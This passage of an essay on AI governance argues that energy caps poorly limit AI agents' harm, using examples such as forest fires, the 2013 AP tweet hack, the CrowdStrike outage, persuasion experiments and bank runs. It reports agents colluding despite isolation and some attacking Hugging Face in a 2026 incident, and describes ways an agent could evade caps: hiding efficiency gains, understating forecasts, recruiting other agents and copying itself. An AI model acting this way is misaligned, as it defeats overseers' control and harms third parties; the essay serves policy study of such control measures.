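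The remaining reply is that officials can lower the cap as technology improves, as they do with limits on car emissions. Every few months, they could measure how many joules the best available system needs for a fixed set of tasks and lower the cap to match. If efficiency improves 4.2-fold a year, the joules needed halve about every six months, and if it improves 8.4-fold, they halve about every four. With only an annual review, an agent could therefore reach about four to eight times the intended output before each cut.

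More frequent reviews wouldn't catch unpublished improvements. Omohundro expected a resource-limited agent to look for more efficient methods, and a capable one could find them between reviews and keep them secret. Lowering the cap also restricts harmless users with older equipment. The newest chips are about 5.4 times as efficient as those in a hospital's five-year-old server, so a cap set for the newest chips would allow the hospital less than a fifth of the computing intended.

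Officials could give each type of chip its own energy allowance, but that would amount to capping operations and using joules to count them. The yearly correction would no longer need the factor of 1.4 for more efficient chips, but it would still need the part for better software, which is larger and harder for an outsider to measure.

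## Small actions that release large amounts of energy

Better chips and software let an agent do more with its own energy. An agent can also cause effects that take more energy than it uses, by releasing energy already stored elsewhere. Lighting a fuse, opening a sluice gate and pushing a flowerpot off a balcony are all examples of triggering, in which the action supplies a little energy and a larger store supplies the rest.

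### Mayer and Maxwell on small causes

The German physician Robert Mayer was one of the first people to argue that the total amount of energy never changes. His 1842 paper relied on the principle that a cause equals its effect, so a given amount of motion always turns into the same amount of heat. His 1876 essay, translated into Portuguese as *Sobre a Deflagração*, describes cases of *Auslösung*, or release, which seem to break this rule. For example, a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen does nothing until a spark makes it explode, and slight pressure from a finger fires a gun.

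In such cases, Mayer argued, the cause is usually tiny compared with the effect, and no quantitative relation connects the two. He saw no conflict with his principle, because "cause" means something different here. Motion turns into heat, whereas a spark only allows an explosion to start. He concluded that release can't be treated mathematically, because nobody can count it in units.

Mayer noticed that people enjoy causing large effects with small actions. As a boy, he spent free afternoons at a sawmill, pressing a lever that opened the sluice gate and started the machinery. He thought the wish for a large effect also motivated arson, assassinations and wrecking trains by rolling stones onto the rails. He wrote that if anyone could blow up the planet like a vessel full of dynamite, enough people would be ready to do it at any time.

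The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had described the same thing three years earlier in *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* (1873), written for a Cambridge discussion club. He calls a system unstable if an infinitely small difference in its present state can make a finite difference to its state a finite time later. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, the spark that kindles a great forest, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Each system holds potential energy that can't turn into motion until the system reaches a certain configuration. The work needed to get it there may be infinitesimally small and "bears no definite proportion" to the energy released.

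Maxwell called these configurations singular points. He thought that more complex beings have more of them, and that all great human achievements depend on using them when they occur.

### The gain of a match

Mayer was too pessimistic about mathematics. We can measure the energy of a spark and the energy of the explosion, and divide one by the other:

gain = energy released or redirected ÷ energy spent on the action.

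A spark of about 20 millionths of a joule can ignite hydrogen in air. Burning one gram of hydrogen releases about 120,000 joules, about 6 billion times the energy of the spark. Mayer and Maxwell were right that the energy of the spark doesn't determine how much energy is released. The same spark would release a thousand times as much energy from a kilogram of hydrogen, and none from sand.

A forest fire started with a match involves at least two releases of energy. Striking the match against a friction force of 5 newtons over 4 centimetres takes 0.2 joules, and the match releases about 1,000 joules as it burns, or about 5,000 times as much. If the forest floor has 2 kilograms of dry fuel per square metre, all of it burns, and each kilogram releases 18 million joules, the fire releases 36 million joules per square metre.

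| Where the fire stops | Energy released, in joules | Gain over the burning match |
|---|---|---|
| The match goes out on wet leaves | 0 | 0 |
| 1 square metre | 3.6 × 10⁷ | 36,000 |
| 1 hectare | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 360 million |
| 1,000 hectares | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 360 billion |

The last fire releases 100 gigawatt-hours, which is a million times a cap of 100 kWh. Gains in a chain multiply, so the total gain from the strike is 5,000 × 360 billion, or 1.8 × 10¹⁵. The assumed fuel load matters much less than the area burned, because halving the load only halves the gain, while a stream or road in the right place can reduce the area, and therefore the gain, a thousandfold.

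The case for an energy cap depends on a fixed limit to how much of any effect one joule can produce. When a small action releases stored energy, the only limit is the size of the largest store within reach. A match that starts a forest fire obeys the second law of thermodynamics, since the forest and the match together have less usable energy after the fire than before. But the law protects people only if the cap also counts the forest's energy.

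### Why the gain belongs to the surroundings

Mayer's sawmill had the three things that a high gain requires. The pond stored energy, the water was unstable in the loose sense that only the gate held it in place, and a channel gave it a path to the wheel. In a drought, with a gate rusted shut, or with a blocked channel, the boy could have pressed the lever just as hard without turning the wheel.

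Maxwell's rock shows the same dependence over time. If it weighs 10 tonnes and falls 500 metres, it releases about 49 million joules, so a push that takes 100 joules has a gain of 490,000. Once the rock is lying in the valley, a second push has a gain of about zero, even though nothing about the person pushing has changed.

Chemists also leave the trigger out of their equations. The equation for burning hydrogen, 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O, has no term for the spark. Gerhard Wagner describes how German philosophers used this omission in the yearbook *Zyklos 2* (2015, edited by Endreß, Lichtblau and Moebius). Wilhelm Windelband said in 1894 that an explosion has two causes, the nature of the explosive material and the spark, and that neither follows from the other. The spark determines when the explosion happens, but the amount of energy it can release depends on the material.

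This suggests another kind of safety measure, which is to make the stored energy itself less dangerous. Maxwell remarked that the conditions under which gun-cotton explodes were far from well known. Chemists focused less on predicting when it would explode by itself than on finding a kind that had never exploded under given storage conditions. Similarly, clearing dead wood or cutting a firebreak protects against fires however they start, even without an agent's involvement.

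### When the thing released is not energy

Maxwell's "little word" that starts a war releases some energy from shells and fuel, but joules don't measure most of what matters about a war. Wagner traces a similar idea to the philosopher Heinrich Rickert, who held that equations between cause and effect apply only to a world described in quantities. In his view, historians work with what he called causal inequalities, and can freely trace an important event to an unimportant cause.

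On 23 April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that there had been two explosions at the White House and President Obama was injured. The message had 71 characters, or 568 bits at 8 bits each. Erasing that many bits takes at least about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, the Landauer limit. Typing it in one minute on a 50-watt laptop would have taken about 3,000 joules.

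The main American share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large companies, lost $136.5 billion. That is almost $2 billion per character. Crude oil prices and government bond yields also dipped, according to Associated Press (2013). The agency issued its correction at 1:12 p.m., and prices then recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen.

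The $136.5 billion figure overstates the harm because it applies a brief price drop to every share, including the great majority that nobody sold. People who sold at the bottom lost money to people who bought there. Unlike a burnt forest, which takes decades to grow back, the market returned to near its old level within minutes.

The message could have this effect because it appeared to come from the AP and because of who was reading it. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* puts the account's following at nearly 2 million. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) argues that one tweet alone can't explain the fall. It points to thousands of retweets, to investors who trusted the AP enough not to check, and probably to high-speed automated trading. It counts about 4,000 retweets in less than a minute, but ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends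 False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) gives about the same number for the 15 minutes before Twitter suspended the account. If ABC's figure is right, the retweets explain less of a fall that was over in minutes, and the trading programs may explain more.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tests how AI trading agents respond to false tweets. An agent with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowed money traded about $16,000 of shares after each successful tweet. The paper estimates that each of these trades costs the agent $5 to $20 in worse prices, so a million agents reading the same tweet would lose around $10 million. They would lose more if they all traded within seconds, and this extra loss would grow faster than the number of agents. A market fall like the one in 2013 would also require three conditions that the attacker doesn't pay for: a message that reaches many traders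 at once, a market with few buyers, and no time for a human to intervene.

The second case was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update of about 40 kilobytes to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software look for a twenty-first value where only twenty existed, and because the software runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. Many machines restarted, read the same file and crashed again. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

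CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers had to be visited in person so that someone could delete it by hand, which took days in some places. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Sending the 40-kilobyte file to 8.5 million machines moves 340 gigabytes. At 0.1 kWh per gigabyte, which is probably too high, that takes 34 kWh, so an agent with a 100 kWh cap could have sent the file almost three times.

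CrowdStrike's remedy was much like the gun-cotton chemists'. The company promised to send later updates to a few machines first and watch for crashes before sending them to everyone, so that a bad file would reach fewer machines.

Gain is a pure number only when the effect is also measured in energy. The tweet's gain is in dollars per joule and the update's is in machines or dollars per joule, so comparing them requires choosing a unit of harm.

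### Using a lot of energy and doing little harm

An action can also use a lot of energy and do little harm. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes about 14 kWh of electricity, so a smelter that makes 300,000 tonnes a year uses about 11.5 GWh a day. An AI system could run the smelter's power controls.

| Action | Energy the action uses | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Strike a match beside a dry forest | 0.2 joules | Up to 1,000 hectares burn |
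| Post the false AP tweet | About 3,000 joules | $136.5 billion off share values for a few minutes |
| Send the faulty update | About 34 kWh | 8.5 million machines stop, some for days |
| Run a smelter for a day | 11.5 GWh | About 820 tonnes of aluminium |

Running the smelter does some harm, especially if its electricity comes from coal, but its owners and regulators have accepted that harm in advance. Switching off the power is more dangerous, because after several hours without current the molten metal begins to solidify, which can ruin the cells that hold it. An agent that opened the main circuit breaker and kept it open overnight would use almost no energy and reduce the plant's consumption, but it would do far more damage than a year of normal operation.

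An auditor who ranked these four actions by joules would put the smelter at the top and the match at the bottom. Four cases can't show that energy and harm are unrelated in general, and a bigger bomb usually does more damage than a smaller one.

### Scoring decisions instead of joules

One response is to keep the idea of a single measure but stop counting physical energy. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose to score each person, institution or AI system by its

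decision-energy density = rate × impact × reach.

Rate is how many decisions an AI makes in a given time, impact is their average size, and reach is how many places each one takes effect. Suppose a crashed computer has an impact of 1 and a slight voltage adjustment has an impact of 0.001. Multiplying the three quantities, one faulty update a day that crashes 8.5 million machines scores 8.5 million, while a smelter controller that makes 100,000 adjustments a day, each in one place, scores 100. This correctly ranks the update above the controller, whereas measuring in joules reverses the order.

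The problem is how to set the impact scores. The ones used here are invented, and Shu and Wei don't explain how to measure real ones. They leave calibrating their model for particular industries to later work. Before the crash, CrowdStrike would have scored a routine update close to zero. Shu and Wei also accept that decision-energy is not a conserved physical quantity, and compare it to economists' notion of market power. Without conservation, the measure loses the main advantage of joules, which is that an agent can't make more of them by trading.

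Multiplying by an average also hides rare, very large decisions. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day with an impact of 1 gets the same score as one that makes a single decision with an impact of 10,000, although Shu and Wei think such systems differ in kind. They then multiply the score by the share of decisions that can have effects no one outside the system can reverse. If an agent needs approval for 99% of its decisions, this cuts its score a hundredfold, even if the remaining 1% includes the worst thing it could do.

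One of their results does give an energy cap something to do. If each action has a small, independent chance p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance that at least one of N actions does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance p of causing a loss and uses 0.24 Wh, the energy of a median Gemini prompt. A cap of 100 kWh allows 417,000 actions, and the chance of at least one loss is 34%. A cap of 10 kWh allows 41,700 actions and lowers that chance to about 4%. So a cap in joules can limit the rate, the first of the three factors, but not impact or reach.

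Shu and Wei's main recommendation doesn't need the score. They would bar AI systems from making irreversible decisions alone and from directly controlling critical resources, and would let them expand their own powers only slowly unless someone outside approves more. Their list of critical resources includes "high-trust communication channels", which would cover the AP's account. They present a theorem that control stays with human institutions under these rules. In the proof, they argue that the rules put a ceiling on what an AI system controls, but they largely assume that this ceiling is lower than what humans control. The third rule limits only how fast an AI's powers grow, so small permitted steps could add up over many years.

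### Charging the release to the agent

Defenders of an energy cap can answer the match example by having the auditor count the energy an agent releases as well as the energy it uses. The fire would then count as 100 GWh, so an agent with a 100 kWh cap would not be allowed to start it.

The auditor has to charge the agent before the match is lit, which requires a forecast. One method is to multiply the energy of each possible release by its probability. If a forest fire would release 100 GWh, a 100 kWh cap permits the match only if the chance of the fire is below one in a million. Few people could say whether lighting a camping stove on a particular dry afternoon carries a risk of one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, but the first would produce a charge of ten times the cap and the second a tenth of it. If the auditor instead charged for the worst case, the agent could never light a stove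 near a forest.

To make the forecast, the auditor would have to know which stores of energy the agent can reach, how close each is to release, and where the energy would go. The auditor would also have to decide what would have happened anyway, such as a lightning strike the following week, which is the same question that made it hard to say whose energy counts. More effort may not help much because, as Maxwell saw, an unstable system can't be predicted from approximate knowledge of its present state. If the error in a forecast doubles every hour, looking ten hours further ahead takes measurements about a thousand times as precise. The agent itself may be the best forecaster available, but it would have a reason to give low estimates.

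Even with perfect foresight, the charge would be wrong for the other three actions in the table. The tweet released hardly any energy. The update left millions of machines switched off or endlessly restarting, so it may have reduced the energy they used. The smelter would be charged 11.5 GWh a day.

In a more modest version, an auditor could list large stores of energy, such as reservoirs, fuel depots and chemical plants, and forbid the agent to act on any of them without permission. The auditor wouldn't need to predict which action would release the energy, just as fire services can map dry fuel and ban open flames on dangerous days without knowing which match would start a fire. The list would also have to include accounts that millions of people trust and software that updates itself on millions of machines, even though these hold little energy. The rule would then be a list of places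 where the agent may not act, and it would work the same whether or not anyone counted the agent's joules.

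## Moving other people and other machines

An agent can also cause energy use by changing what other people or programs choose to do, without holding or releasing the energy itself. Suppose an agent persuades 1,000 car owners to drive 100 kilometres each. At 7 litres of petrol per trip, they use about 60,000 kWh in total, or 600 times a cap of 100 kWh. A meter on the agent would record none of this, because the owners bought the petrol and chose to drive.

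An agent could move other people and machines by persuading individuals, giving a group a shared signal to act on, or recruiting other software, including copies of itself. An energy cap affects each method differently.

### Persuading people one at a time

The strongest evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. Participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

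Some of the human persuaders were very good. The 87 tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who had competed to change strangers' minds. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

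| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Over two four-hour coaching sessions, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

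In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its writing. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

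Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants in the first three experiments to rate the proposals again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Participants in the fourth experiment got a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas an agent in the outside world would first have to get people to talk to it for 14 minutes.

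### The energy in a conversation

A low estimate of the energy used per conversation is 1.4 Wh, which assumes that each of the six replies used as much as a median Gemini prompt, 0.24 Wh. But the AI's replies were long, and a model has to process the whole conversation before writing the next one. A high estimate is 15 Wh, which assumes 2.5 Wh per reply, the figure for a prompt with 7,500 words of input. Long hidden reasoning would use more energy, but replies that arrive in under a second leave little time for it.

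The listener's 50-watt laptop would use about 12 Wh in those 14 minutes, and the listener's body about 23 Wh, so the AI probably used less energy than the person it was persuading.

At these rates, a cap of 100 kWh a day allows 6,700 to 69,000 conversations a day. The agent would need 2 to 20 years to have one conversation with each of 50 million voters. A cap limits this kind of campaign until models become more efficient, but it gives almost no protection to any one person, such as an engineer at a power station or an official who signs permits.

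Energy would probably not be the first thing to run out. The participants earned about £12 an hour, so 14 minutes of each person's attention cost £2.80. The electricity for the AI's side of the conversation cost at most 0.15 cents.

A capped agent could also change more opinion with the same energy by writing briefly to more people. In the test that slowed the AI down, the unrestricted version wrote about 5.4 times as many words per conversation as the restricted version and shifted opinion by about 14 points, against just under 10. If energy use is proportional to the words written, the restricted version shifted opinion almost four times as much per joule.

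### A message that everyone sees

Persuasion changes what a person thinks about the matter at hand, but a shared signal can move people without changing their minds, if each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The best-known example is the bank run, which Diamond and Dybvig (1983) modeled mathematically in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. Diamond (2007) works through the model with numbers in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*.

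A bank takes $1 from each of 100 depositors and invests it. Each dollar invested becomes $2 if the bank waits, but only $1 if it has to sell early. The bank knows that 25 depositors will need their money early, but not which ones. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever the remaining investments bring in. If a fraction f of the depositors withdraws early, each person who waits gets

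2 × (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f) dollars.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each person who withdraws | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.28 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $1.28 | $1.16 |
| 75 | $1.28 | $0.32 |
| 100 | $1.28 for the first 78, almost nothing for the rest | no one waits |

The two payments are equal when 56.25% of the depositors withdraw. A depositor who doesn't need the money yet is better off waiting if they expect fewer withdrawals than that, and withdrawing if they expect more. The game therefore has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. In one, 25 people withdraw and the bank pays out $168 in total, and in the other, everybody withdraws and it pays out $100.

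Diamond points out that if a newspaper prints a false story that the bank is in trouble, even depositors who know the story is false may run, because they expect other people to act on it. The bank's investments and the depositors' needs are the same as they were that morning. Only the depositors' expectations of each other have changed, and the $68 difference is lost.

The formula doesn't include energy. Learning of an event takes depositors a little energy, but the amount doesn't affect which equilibrium they end up in. Diamond and Dybvig say that any event everyone observes could set off a run, "even sunspots", if people expect others to react to it.

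The signal's effect depends on depositors seeing it and knowing that the others see it too. Michael Chwe's 2001 book *Rational Ritual* calls this condition common knowledge and argues that public ceremonies help people coordinate by creating it. Suppose an agent emailed the false story privately to all 100 depositors, each of whom knew it was false and thought nobody else had received it. Each would expect the usual 25 withdrawals and do nothing. One public post would take less energy than a hundred emails and could empty the bank. Diamond mentions that banks have reason to build large lobbies, because a queue that reaches the street shows passers-by that a run may have started.

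### Silicon Valley Bank, 9 March 2023

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, announced that it was selling some of its securities and wanted to raise capital. Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank* quotes Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, as saying that uninsured depositors read this as a sign of distress. Customers then used social media and personal contacts to spread the word about withdrawing their money, according to a background paper for the California State Assembly.

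The California DFPI (2023), the state's financial regulator, reports that on 9 March the bank received requests to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, about a quarter of its deposits. By the end of the day its cash balance was about minus $958 million. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* adds that managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

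Sources disagree about how much of this the signal caused. In its closure order, the California DFPI described the bank as sound until 9 March, which would make the run a nearly pure case of Diamond and Dybvig's bad equilibrium. In a later review, the Federal Reserve found that the bank was highly vulnerable and had failed its own tests of whether it could raise cash in a crisis. The review is more convincing because its staff had time to examine the records, while the DFPI wrote its order in a hurry. The announcement set off a run on a bank that was already fragile.

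Fragility alone doesn't explain which banks had runs, though. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that month, two of which failed. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that many banks with similarly weak finances had no run, and that the banks with runs were disproportionately publicly traded. Every depositor can see a falling share price, and knows that the others can see it too. A fairly small number of large depositors drove the runs, so a signal may not need to reach many people.

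Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) found in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* that, during the run, heavy attention to a bank on Twitter predicted losses in its share price over the following hours, especially for banks with a high risk of a run. Negative wording did not make the runs worse. Attention may partly have followed the trouble, so this doesn't prove that attention caused the losses, but it is consistent with the model's idea that how many people see a message matters more than how alarming it is.

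Another public message helped to end the panic. On Sunday 12 March, regulators announced that they would cover all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in New York, Rappler reported. The outflows stopped on 14 March, as quickly as they had started, according to the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2024).

No AI caused any of this. But if an agent had posted the first warning, its meter would have shown only the few watt-hours needed to write it. The customers' phones and the banks' computers would have used the rest of the energy, and other people would have paid for it.

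### Recruiting and copying software

An agent can also enlist other software, and this has already happened on a large scale during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI evaluation organisation METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents from 7 to 13 July. They were supposed to be isolated from each other. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR also found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

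A cap of 100 kWh a day on each agent would have allowed 1,200 agents up to 120,000 kWh a day, or 840,000 kWh over the week. Probably none of them would have reached the cap, because an agent would need more than half of a server with eight H100 chips to itself all day, and operators usually run many agents on one server.

A cap of 100 kWh a day on the whole group would have been much tighter. It would have given each agent 83 Wh a day, not enough for two long reasoning requests at 50 Wh each. It is less clear whether the cap would have prevented the coordination. If writing each of the 70,000 messages took 1.1 Wh, as much as a standard agent request, the messages needed only 77 kWh of the 700 kWh allowed for the week. If each took 50 Wh, they needed 3,500 kWh, five times the allowance. The agents' other work would also have counted toward the cap, so they would probably have had to cut back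 sharply on some of their activity.

A cap on the total has an advantage here, because nobody has to discover that the agents are cooperating. The sum is the same whether or not they communicate. For the same reason, the cap is imprecise and would restrict 1,200 separate agents sorting invoices as severely as 1,200 agents planning an attack.

The cap also depends on someone being able to add up the total. OpenAI ran all these agents, so it could have metered them together, and a rule that helpers must share their parent's budget would have covered any helpers the agents started. But suppose 1,200 households each own one agent, and one agent recruits the others by message. Each agent then stays within its household's allowance, and no meter covers them all.

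A capped agent could also copy itself to other machines. Sending a one-terabyte model over the internet takes at most about 100 kWh, at the same high rate of 0.1 kWh per gigabyte used for the faulty CrowdStrike update, so the agent could send out perhaps one copy a day. It would use far less energy if it sent instructions to a copy of the same model that somebody else was already running. In both cases the new agent would run on its host's electricity.

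### The people who act are responsible too

Defenders of an energy cap can reply that an agent shouldn't be held responsible for what other people freely do. The car owners could have stayed at home. Participants in the persuasion experiments mostly shifted their views by a few points and then drifted back. Everyone who acts on a message is also limited by their own money and petrol, and by the law.

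This reply would make the accounting boundary much simpler. An auditor could count the energy used by every machine the agent operates against the agent's cap, and stop counting wherever a person makes a choice. The school's caretaker, the newspaper's readers and the bank's depositors would all be outside the boundary.

Holding people responsible for what they agree to do works reasonably well when they know what they are agreeing to, and less well when they don't. In the persuasion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). We don't usually hold fraud victims responsible for sending the money, and an agent that moves people with false claims is in the fraudster's position.

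Bank runs cause a different difficulty, because a bank can fail without any depositor doing anything wrong. Once a depositor expects most of the others to withdraw, withdrawing is the right decision. Holding each depositor responsible for their own withdrawal doesn't give any of them a reason to wait.

Limits on what each person can do don't usefully limit the group either. Each depositor could withdraw only what was in their account, yet withdrawals still totaled $42 billion in a day. Recruited software can't be responsible in the way a person can. Its owner might be, but may not know the software was recruited.

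The defenders are right that other people's judgement is a safeguard, but it works independently of the cap, and lowering the cap wouldn't make anyone harder to fool.

### Do law, ownership and trust have a price in joules?

The regulators' announcement of 12 March moved a great deal of money because of who made it. Diamond and Dybvig explain that a government can make a believable promise to repay depositors without the large reserves a private insurer would need, because it can tax people. If depositors believe that the government will repay them whatever happens, none of them has a reason to run, so in Diamond and Dybvig's simplest model the government never has to pay.

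Banks can also prevent a run with a rule. If the bank in Diamond's example announces that it will pay only the first 25 people who withdraw early, everyone else knows they will get $1.81 by waiting, so the run never starts. But banks can't always predict how many people will need their money early, so the rule may turn away some who do.

Institutions do use energy. Courts, tax offices and police forces need buildings, food and fuel, and without them nobody would believe the promise. But this doesn't provide a rate for converting energy into credibility. An insurance company with the same offices and the same electricity bill could not have made that announcement credibly.

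The promise also cost money. The Federal Reserve set up an emergency lending programme on the same day, and the GAO reports that banks owed it about $74 billion by 19 April. Here, too, we can't tell from the sum lent how many joules were involved.

Ownership lets someone direct energy without moving any of it. A 100 MW power station can produce 2.4 GWh a day, and signing it over to a new owner doesn't change that. A cap on energy held would cover an agent that acquired the station if the auditor counted what the agent legally controls, but it would not cover an agent whose advice the owner always takes. If an agent won a court order, the police would enforce it using their own cars and fuel.

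Trust fits an energy account worst of all. Usable energy was appealing because no exchange can increase it in a closed system. But when two firms keep their promises to each other, both end up with more trust, so a fixed stock of joules can't limit it. Trust can also disappear in an afternoon without anyone else gaining it.

### Measuring whether influence scales with energy

Influence may still be related to energy. An agent that talks to people one at a time needs more joules to reach more of them, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, in mass persuasion, reach may matter more than skill. Researchers could measure how close the relationship is.

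To test individual persuasion, researchers could give the same AI different amounts of energy per conversation, such as 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 Wh, randomly assign participants to each amount, and measure their opinions immediately afterwards and six months later. If a tenth of the energy produced about a tenth of the change, a cap would limit influence in proportion. Existing evidence suggests a weaker link, since cutting the AI's words by four-fifths in one test reduced the effect by only about 30%. But that test also slowed the replies, and nobody measured the electricity used. Another version could give the AI a fixed total amount of energy and let it decide how many people to talk to, as a capped agent would have to.

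Researchers could test the effect of shared signals by having volunteers play Diamond's bank game for small sums. They would warn some groups privately and others publicly, using the same amount of energy to send each warning. A large difference in withdrawals would mean that the energy used doesn't determine the effect. If the difference was small, and messages that used more energy reliably influenced more people, the case for an energy cap would be stronger than it looks now.

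Software would be the easiest to test. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same total energy and the same harmless task, and let only one group communicate. If communication made little difference, regulators could cap the total energy without considering how the agents were organised. If the communicating group did five times as much with the same energy, a cap based on what isolated agents can do would be five times too loose.
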